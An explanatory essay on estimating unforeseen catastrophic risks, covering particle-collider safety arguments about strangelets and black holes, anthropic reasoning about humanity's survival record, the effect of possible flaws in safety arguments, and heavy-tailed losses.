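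She could instead apply the Good-Turing method to the stories. Suppose ten teams work separately and write 200 scenarios between them, and 40 of these describe a kind of disaster that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next scenario will be of a new kind is 40/200, or 20%. If this estimate later falls to 1%, the teams are running out of ideas. But it covers only the disasters that people like them can imagine, which may not include everything that can happen. In 1898, when the Curies announced the discovery of radium, ten teams of chemists might have listed burns, poisonings and explosions until nothing new came up, without anyone thinking of radiation sickness.

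A better test is to compare the list with later events. Publishing each story, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, creates a dated list that nobody can quietly extend afterwards. If 50 incidents then occur and ten match no published story, the list is missing roughly a fifth of incidents like these. If all 50 match, the list misses less than about 6% of such incidents, with 95% confidence by the rule of three, provided the incidents are independent and come from an unchanging source. The agency would have to decide beforehand what counts as a match, since almost any incident fits a story as vague as "the system fails and people are harmed".

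Even a good result would apply only to kinds of incident common enough to supply 50 cases. A list could cover every fire and leak at a laboratory and still omit an accident that would kill millions. A long list may also make the analyst who wrote it overconfident. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who knows how much she has speculated may underestimate how much is still unimagined, while one who has not speculated at all might suppose that a great deal is.

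## What does survival so far show about unimagined dangers?

Humanity's long survival is evidence that extinction is unlikely in any given year, whatever the cause. An asteroid, a disease or something no scientist has yet described could each have ended humanity, so the evidence covers all of them, and we don't need a list of dangers to use it. Physicists have applied the same reasoning to the survival of the Moon, the planets and the stars to assess the risks of experiments.

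### Nature's own collisions

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could destroy the universe. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might start a change to a more stable one. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy all present forms of matter. According to the physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Hut and Rees showed that any foreseeable collider was much less likely to trigger vacuum decay than nature was to have already triggered it close enough for the effects to have reached us.

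They could say this because of cosmic rays, which are particles that magnetic fields accelerate to enormous speeds all over the galaxy (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). These particles have been hitting everything in the galaxy for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can supply.

The argument was harder to apply in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The worry was that a collision might produce a negatively charged strangelet, which would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it in this way.

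Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this reasoning. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever the collision produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up when it hit other nuclei. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon could therefore have lasted billions of years even if RHIC was dangerous.

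Dar and colleagues found that nature also makes slow products in the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. Strangelets made this way would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. If *p* is the probability that one collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet, the calculation runs roughly as follows.

1. Over ten billion years, enough strangelets would have collected in the gas to give each star like the Sun about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them.
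2. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year in each galaxy.
3. A star consumed this way would explode like a supernova. Galaxies have fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a new type that added half as many again. That limits *p* to less than 10⁻¹⁹.
4. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is below 2 in a billion per year.

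If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, the bound might be a hundred times weaker. Dar and colleagues concluded from their main bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound does not show this. At the bound's limit of 2 in a billion per year, the chance of disaster within 500 million years would be about 63%.

The bound is much weaker for the Large Hadron Collider, whose collisions between lead nuclei have about 30 times as much energy. Cosmic rays of that energy are rarer, so the safety margin falls by a factor of about 53,000 and the bound rises to roughly one in 10,000 per year. Dar and colleagues advised improving the argument before those experiments began. They noted that the margin would grow by a factor of about 100 billion if collisions between iron nuclei, which are far more common in space, were as likely to produce strangelets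 as collisions between lead nuclei.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for other ways the natural record might mislead. A strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay long before it drifted into a star. It might also be harmless when it absorbs hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas in space, but dangerous when it absorbs heavier nuclei. Kent thought such possibilities remote, but nobody had shown them to be less likely than 2 in a billion.

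The Moon's survival is evidence against any disaster that fast collisions could start there, even one nobody has described. The supernova bound used to repair the argument applies only to something that drifts, collects in stars and makes them explode, so physicists had to describe that danger before they could bound it.

### Only survivors can look back

The Earth's own survival is also difficult to use as evidence, because only survivors can examine the record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes this bias as an observation selection effect.

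Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that our survival so far is less reassuring than it seems. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone asking about it would be living in a lucky region that had escaped. They therefore looked for facts that could have been different and still had people around to observe them. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old.

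This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay. Its effects travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another place before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form planets that late, and most observers would live on older planets. For example, if it struck each region once in a billion years on average, a region would be about 150 times as likely to survive for 4.1 billion years as for 9.1 billion. They combined such factors with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that the average interval is at least 1.1 billion years.

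That puts the natural rate below about one in a billion per year. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so the rate for accelerators would be below about one in a trillion per year.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that formation dates are not evidence about most of these catastrophes. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed early and one that formed late have the same chance of lasting the few billion years that intelligent life needs, whatever that rate is. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use formation dates as evidence about vacuum decay. His objection has little force against that use, because vacuum decay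 can destroy a region before any planet forms there.

His other objection is harder to answer. Under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, and the bound becomes one in ten billion. Anyone who claims a bound of one in a trillion has to show that those assumptions are almost certainly wrong. The chance of a mistake in the argument may also be far larger than the risk it is supposed to bound.

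### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same idea to our own species. If the chance of extinction in a year is a small number *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

e^(−*μt*).

Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. At a constant annual extinction rate *μ*, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000*μ*). That chance is one in a million if *μ* is about 1 in 14,000, and smaller if *μ* is higher. It is one in ten if *μ* is about 1 in 87,000. The rule of three uses the same reasoning with a different level of confidence. Counting from an older starting point gives a tighter upper limit on *μ*.

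| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Annual rate at which survival has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the rate varied over the period, the limits apply to its average. The one in a million is the chance of surviving at a given rate, which is different from the chance that the rate is that high, so someone who began with very strong reasons to expect a high rate could still believe the rate is high.

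Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether an observation selection effect might have made these limits too low, since a species can study its own record only after it develops something like language, writing and science. Suppose this development depends on a chance event that could come at any time. If the extinction rate were very high, most such species would die out first, and the few that succeeded would have done so unusually early. For example, if extinction took 1,000 years on average and science took a million, the successful species would typically have a history of only about 1,000 years. Our history of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against a high rate, and in this model correcting for the selection effect always less than doubles the limits.

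The correction can become large if species always take a fixed time to develop science. If none could do so in under 200,000 years, every species that studied its past would find that it had survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because chance affects almost everything in biology and culture. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

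They also compared the limits with evidence less affected by the bias. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance for a single species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen much more often, perhaps once every 17,000 years, but humans survived the largest of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

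### Does the missing evidence matter?

In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom coined the term "anthropic shadow" for catastrophes that nobody could discover in their own past. In their main example, each period has a one in two chance of a huge eruption, and people have a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption. Survivors tend to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they see. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people who trust the historical record will underestimate such dangers.

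*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) replies that this ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose people have survived eleven periods, found one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven.

- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 0.14% if eruptions have a one in two chance, and about 39% if they have a one in eleven chance. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about 280.
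- Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two. This is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors described.
- The two facts together favour the lower figure by a factor of about 72, exactly as if someone had tossed a coin eleven times and got one head.

The deadliness of the eruptions does not affect the final answer, because for a given number of eruptions, the chance that humanity would survive them all is the same whichever eruption rate is right.

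Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody would accuse her of survivorship bias if she took humanity's long survival as evidence that the risk is low. A human who has studied the same history knows the same facts, except that he knows he is the human rather than the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should change the human's estimate of the danger from volcanoes.

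He thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a similar mistake when they corrected their limits. They took it as given that humans had survived long enough to become scientists, but surviving that long is evidence of a low extinction rate. Including that evidence restores the original limits, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, so his criticism strengthens their conclusion.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already defended the simple estimate, while admitting that many clever people disagree. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues the opposite. It estimates that the Earth's future habitable time is likely reduced by a factor of ten to a hundred, and warns that a natural disaster may be so overdue that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. If Thomas is right, survival gives no reason to expect the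 world to be that fragile.

His argument depends on the premise that, in ordinary situations, people should match their confidence to known chances without first settling how they would reason if they had no idea who they were. He expects others to dispute this. Other approaches begin with the question of which population of observers people should regard themselves as typical of. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about life elsewhere in the universe, still treats the choice of population as a problem. For human extinction, the disagreement has modest practical effects unless science needs a long, nearly fixed time to develop.

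### Dangers with no past

These limits apply only to hazards that existed during the period counted. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 of humanity's 200,000 years, so surviving the earlier years is no evidence about the danger from them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

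Some natural dangers have also changed. A new disease can now cross the world by aeroplane. The survival record still gives partial information about this risk, because anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have raised it to at least 14 times the highest level consistent with that record. The record is also relevant to particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, but a wholly new technology may have no natural counterpart.

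In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the extinction study, estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gave asteroids and comets 1 in a million, supervolcanoes 1 in 10,000, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and artificial intelligence 1 in 10. He also gave 1 in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen.

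Ord pointed out that scientists who drew up such a list in 1930 would have missed most of today's entries. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and genetic engineering came decades later. Even after 1945, nearly 40 years passed before anyone realised that nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. The more recently discovered dangers on his list also tend to look larger. If that pattern continues, the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has identified yet, either because people have overlooked an effect of an existing technology or because the technology does not exist yet. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) likewise predicts that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible.

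The history is good evidence that lists of technological dangers go out of date. The evidence that newer dangers are larger is weaker, because it comes from Ord's own judgements. Recent dangers may also look larger because people know less about them. Asteroids might seem a likely cause of extinction to someone who knew how violent an impact can be but not how rarely large ones happen. A long record of impacts has lowered that estimate, but no such record exists for engineered pandemics. Future generations may also become better at preventing disasters, which would break the trend.

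In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, about one thirty-third of Ord's figure for unforeseen risks. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why such guesses can differ so much. Somebody who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion. Nothing comparable limits a guess about the chance of human extinction from bioterrorism, and there is even less to go on when nobody has described the danger.

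The record since 1945 is too short to show how large the risk is. By the rule of three, 80 years without an existential catastrophe rules out only annual risks above about 4%, which is about a hundred times the rate implied by Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century. The chance of getting through those 80 years would have been about 97% if Ord's rate had applied throughout, and about 99.9% at Pamlin and Armstrong's rate.

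## What if the argument that an experiment is safe is wrong?

Physicists derive their bounds on collider disasters from long arguments about cosmic rays, supernovae and the ages of planets, and people make mistakes in long arguments. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how the possibility of such mistakes affects estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose scientists report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the chance if their argument is sound, but whoever decides whether to run the experiment also needs to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

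Write *X* for "the catastrophe happens" and *A* for "the argument is sound". By the rules of probability,

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the scientists would hardly change the total by refining their own figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Even if they had concluded that a catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

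The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low and the stakes are very high. Adding 0.001% makes little difference to a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. An extra one in a million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

The part of the formula that allows for a flaw works like the catch-all at the end of a list of dangers. It covers anything the scientists failed to imagine, as well as ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

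### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. The theory and the model only need to be accurate enough for the purpose. If each of the three parts has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the chance that all three are is about 99.7% (0.999³).

Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth. He calculated an age of between 20 and 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat moves through it, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so checking every line of his work would not have revealed the omission.

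The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were expert physicists who knew that a mistake could do great harm, but their model still contained an error. They expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and got 15 million. They understood the relevant physics, but had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

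Ord and colleagues cite the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter as an example of a calculation error. A contractor's software produced results in imperial units, but NASA's software was written for metric ones.

### How often are scientists wrong?

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retracted papers. Cokol, Iossifov and their co-authors found that journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

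Ord and colleagues also use studies of hospitals, where staff gave the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time. They suggest a lower rate of 1 mistake in 1,000 for each simple calculation, because risk assessors probably calculate more carefully and have more time to check. Small chances add up in a long argument. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on strangelets at RHIC, the Brookhaven collider. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake overall, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 3%.

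Neither comparison transfers easily to physics. Over a third of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for something other than an honest mistake. Few biomedical papers are checked as thoroughly as a collider's safety report, and a nurse measuring out a drug doesn't have months to repeat the calculation, as a physicist can. But biologists who build on a false result may discover that it doesn't work, while physicists who rely on a false safety argument will probably notice nothing, because most experiments are harmless anyway.

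The record of collider safety arguments is short but more relevant. The first version of the Brookhaven laboratory's review of RHIC used the phrase "a comfortable margin of error" for bounds that included a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent objected, and the reviewers removed the phrase. He later guessed how they had gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would already have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have produced only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a one in 10,000 risk.

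Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original version, and he knew of no effort to have them reauthorised after the revision. The reviewers said their theoretical arguments were convincing enough without the bounds.

Ord and colleagues give another example of a flaw in a safety argument. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored the observation selection effect. But if Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, ignoring the effect was not a flaw.

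Kent made a mistake too, doubling one of the Brookhaven bounds when he copied it. He did not correct the figure until 2015, after Eric Johnson queried it. The mistake did not materially affect his argument. There are too few papers to calculate an error rate, but mistakes in this field seem more common than one in a thousand. As far as anyone knows, none of them concealed a real danger.

### The Large Hadron Collider

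According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once gave the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small must be conditional on the safety argument being sound, because nobody could be that sure they had made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues therefore asked what would have to be true for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose also that there was only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument, which they considered generous. The probability of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below

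0.00000015 / 0.0001 = 0.0015,

or 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it. They stressed that the numbers were illustrations and did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Their conclusion was that the safety report should not be the last word, and that people from outside theoretical physics should help with further work.

A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent had earlier multiplied Dar and colleagues' main bound on the risk from RHIC, 2 in 100 million over ten years, by the world's population of about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten or lower. If the limit were ten and the chance of a flaw were still 1 in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw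 would have to be below about 1 in 65,000.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply it by the number of people on Earth. His objection is fair if anyone took the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast, because a bound is not an estimate. Kent agreed with that, but replied that someone who relies on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

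Kent also derived a much stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste. For accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, the rules call for further efforts to reduce the risk until the annual chance of serious harm is below one in a million. Scaled up to the Earth's whole population, this standard requires a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If the loss of future generations counts too, his rough figure is 10⁻²².

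With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, even the 10⁻¹⁵ standard would require the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to be below one in 100 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could show that. Kent acknowledged that people might call his standards impossibly utopian, but answered that more theoretical research, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have greatly tightened the bounds for RHIC.

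### Three arguments about black holes

One way to reduce the chance of a fatal flaw is to add another argument that would still hold if the first one failed. CERN had already needed to do this. Its 2003 safety panel expected any black holes from the collider to evaporate harmlessly, but Physics World reports that some physicists still speculated that they might not. *The Black Hole Case* says doubts raised by the physicist William Unruh weakened the panel's argument. CERN set up a new panel in 2007, which relied on a detailed study by Giddings and Mangano (2008). *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed.

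1. **Black holes would decay.** Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole gives off what physicists call Hawking radiation and vanishes almost at once. A more general rule of quantum mechanics also implies that if particles can combine to make a black hole, it can decay into particles again. The new panel's report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, acknowledges that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly.
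2. **Stable black holes would have stopped in the Earth or the Sun.** Most would form from charged quarks and so carry an electric charge, and ordinary matter slows charged objects down. If the collider could make such black holes, cosmic rays would have made them for billions of years, and the Earth and Sun have survived. This argument fails if black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate.
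3. **Neutral, stable black holes would grow too slowly or would have destroyed stars.** The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If this effect stops at less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to grow dangerous. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no gap.

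If each argument had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But Kent had warned in the RHIC case that theoretical arguments and bounds from astronomy are not independent, because physicists use theory to derive the bounds. Here, the arguments about charge and about stars both depend on how often cosmic rays make the same things as the collider. If there were a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ruined both, the chance of all three failing would be at least 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million.

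The link between decay and charge favours safety. Black holes are thought to lose charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about one, they are probably wrong about the other. Black holes that fail to evaporate would then stay charged and stop in the Earth or the Sun.

The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the study. The committee considered the white-dwarf argument entirely valid for this collider but in need of more work for much more powerful ones. Giddings and Mangano had a similar argument about neutron stars for those more powerful colliders, but the committee noted that it relies on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that "do require confirmation".

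Ord and colleagues praise the study's structure and agree that the three arguments together are much stronger than any one alone. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it impartially. CERN's arrangements fell short of this because Mangano belonged to the panel that relied on his study. *The Black Hole Case* points out that nobody had presented the panel as independent.

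Extra arguments about black holes also don't reduce the chance that the danger is something else. Giddings and Mangano think their bounds probably extend to other objects that are produced at similar energies and interact with matter about as strongly, but an unlisted danger of a different kind could fall outside all three arguments.

### Would the method forbid dropping a pencil?

Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If a tiny chance of error is enough to raise an alarm, the method might forbid everything. A reader made this objection in the comments on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. He invented the "pencilet", a theory on which a pencil dropped fast enough turns all matter in the universe into pencil. He gave the case against pencilets a one in 10,000 chance of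 being wrong, and gave pencilets a one in ten chance of being real if it was. That makes one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion. (He wrote that the deaths would be in the millions, which is a small piece of evidence about how often people miscalculate.)

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. The same reply also works against Crease's imaginary theory about murderous poets, since anyone can invent an opposite theory in which banning poetry causes the murders.

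But the reply also limits what the method can show about colliders. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that *failing* to run the collider might cause human extinction, if people one day need a technology that depends on its discoveries. Treating the two possibilities differently requires judging that destruction by the collider is more plausible. Physicists had some basis for this judgement with black holes, because serious theories with extra dimensions allowed the collider to make them. If nobody has described a danger, there is no mechanism to compare. The collider still differs from dropping a pencil, which people have done countless times, because a new machine may do something new. How much that matters depends on how closely cosmic rays have already done the same thing.

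*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares the risk from AI with the risk to the Challenger shuttle, discusses the same worry under the name "Pascal's mugging". It argues that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't apply to the collider, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

### Does the argument apply to itself?

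Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake in their own paper. They accept this, and show that it makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a reported one in a billion at face value. In the remaining 10% of cases, the right figure is one in a million. The average is

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001,

or about one in 10 million. Even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore use a figure about a hundred times the reported one.

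This reply answers general doubts about the method, but it does not justify the one-in-a-million figure, which came from two numbers chosen as an example.

### How likely is a catastrophe if the argument fails?

The most serious objection concerns the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. One of Schneier's readers compared the collider paper to a paper arguing that he will not be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he does not have a one in 10,000 chance of being impaled, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues avoid that mistake by multiplying the chance of a flaw by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. But they admit that the second number is the hardest to estimate and that people have very little idea what it should be.

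The result depends heavily on it. In each row below, the reported risk is one in a billion and the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower than the reported one. A reported figure already close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. Correcting the flaw would therefore probably raise the estimate, but we still don't know whether it would double it or multiply it by 100,000.

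The two unknown numbers also have to refer to the same kind of flaw. If every mistake counts, including Kent's doubled figure, flaws are common but the chance of catastrophe given one is very low. If only mistakes that destroy the whole case for safety count, flaws are rarer and the chance of catastrophe given one is higher. The evidence on retractions and drug doses covers many kinds of mistakes, most of which would not overturn a conclusion that an experiment is safe. Combining a high error rate from that evidence with a high chance of catastrophe given a mistake that destroys the case for safety would exaggerate the risk.

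We can't estimate the missing number by counting past cases either. By the rule of three, we would need about 2,000 flawed safety arguments, none of which concealed a catastrophe, to show that fewer than 0.15% do. Physicists have only a handful of such arguments about destroying the Earth. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that outcome is about equally likely whether the original risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

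So the objection is right that the formula should not be used to estimate the risk of a particular experiment. Crease would call any such estimate fictive, and here he would be right. But the formula still limits how much reassurance a safety argument can give. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is fatally flawed, it cannot on its own show that the risk is below one in 10,000, whatever figure the calculation gives. Justifying a lower figure requires either a separate argument or a reason to think that catastrophe would be unlikely even if the first argument were wrong.

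## What can be said when the worst loss may exceed any on record?

Physicists studying an accident that would destroy the Earth could concentrate on its probability, because the size of the loss was fixed. Floods, wars and financial crashes vary in size, and the worst so far may be much smaller than the worst possible. An insurer could know exactly how often floods happen and still charge far too little because she has never seen a very severe one.

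### How much of the loss lies beyond the record

Suppose every flood costs at least £1 million, and the chance that one costs more than £*x* million is *x*^(−*a*). Statisticians call this a power law, and *a* is its tail exponent. If *a* is 3, a flood is eight times less likely to exceed £20 million than to exceed £10 million. If *a* is 1.2, it is only about 2.3 times less likely. The second distribution has a heavy tail, which here means that extreme cases account for much of the expected loss.

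With *a* at 1.2, the insurer can work out how much the worst 1% of floods contribute.

1. One flood in 100 costs more than about £46 million, because 46^(−1.2) is about 1/100.
2. Under a power law, losses above any level average *a*/(*a* − 1) times that level. Here that is six times, so the worst 1% of floods cost about £280 million each on average.
3. They add 0.01 × £280 million, or £2.8 million, to the expected cost of a flood.
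4. The expected cost of a flood is six times the £1 million minimum, or £6 million. The worst 1% therefore account for about 46% of it.

In general, the share of the expected loss above the level exceeded once in *n* events is *n*^(−(*a* − 1)/*a*).

| Tail exponent *a* | Share above the once-in-100 level | Share above the once-in-10,000 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
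| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

A record of 100 floods has a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. If *a* is 1.2, those worst floods make up almost half of an insurer's expected loss, and an insurer whose record contains none of them has no data on that part of the loss. Lengthening the record to *n* floods reduces the share of expected loss from floods above the once-in-*n* level, but so slowly that the share falls to 5% only when *n* is about 64 million. If *a* is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

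### Reducing exposure instead of estimating it

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, the former derivatives trader Taleb (2008) argues that nobody should rely on statistics for decisions like a flood insurer's, where the tail is heavy and the payoff depends on the size of an event as well as whether it happens. He places such decisions in the "fourth quadrant". The insurer pays more for a bigger flood, whereas a bet on who wins an election pays the same however large the majority.

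Taleb's main evidence comes from financial markets. In one portfolio tied to British interest rates, close to 99% of the movement over 20 years came on a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed. He also estimated tail exponents for economic variables more than 40,000 times and found an average error of more than 1, enough to confuse an exponent of 2 with one of 3. He reports that a smaller change in the exponent can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten.

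He therefore advises people to limit how much an extreme event can harm them, which he calls "clipping tails". A bank can keep spare cash, for example, and an insurer can cap her payouts. The cap makes a mistake about the exponent *a* matter much less. Suppose the insurer thinks *a* is 1.2 when it is really 1.05. Without a cap, her expected cost per flood is £21 million instead of £6 million. With a cap of £46 million per flood, it is £4.5 million instead of £3.7 million.

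This is good advice for an insurer, but the people whose houses flooded still bear the damage above the cap. A country can't cap its losses by contract, so it has to build fewer houses on the flood plain, which has its own drawbacks.

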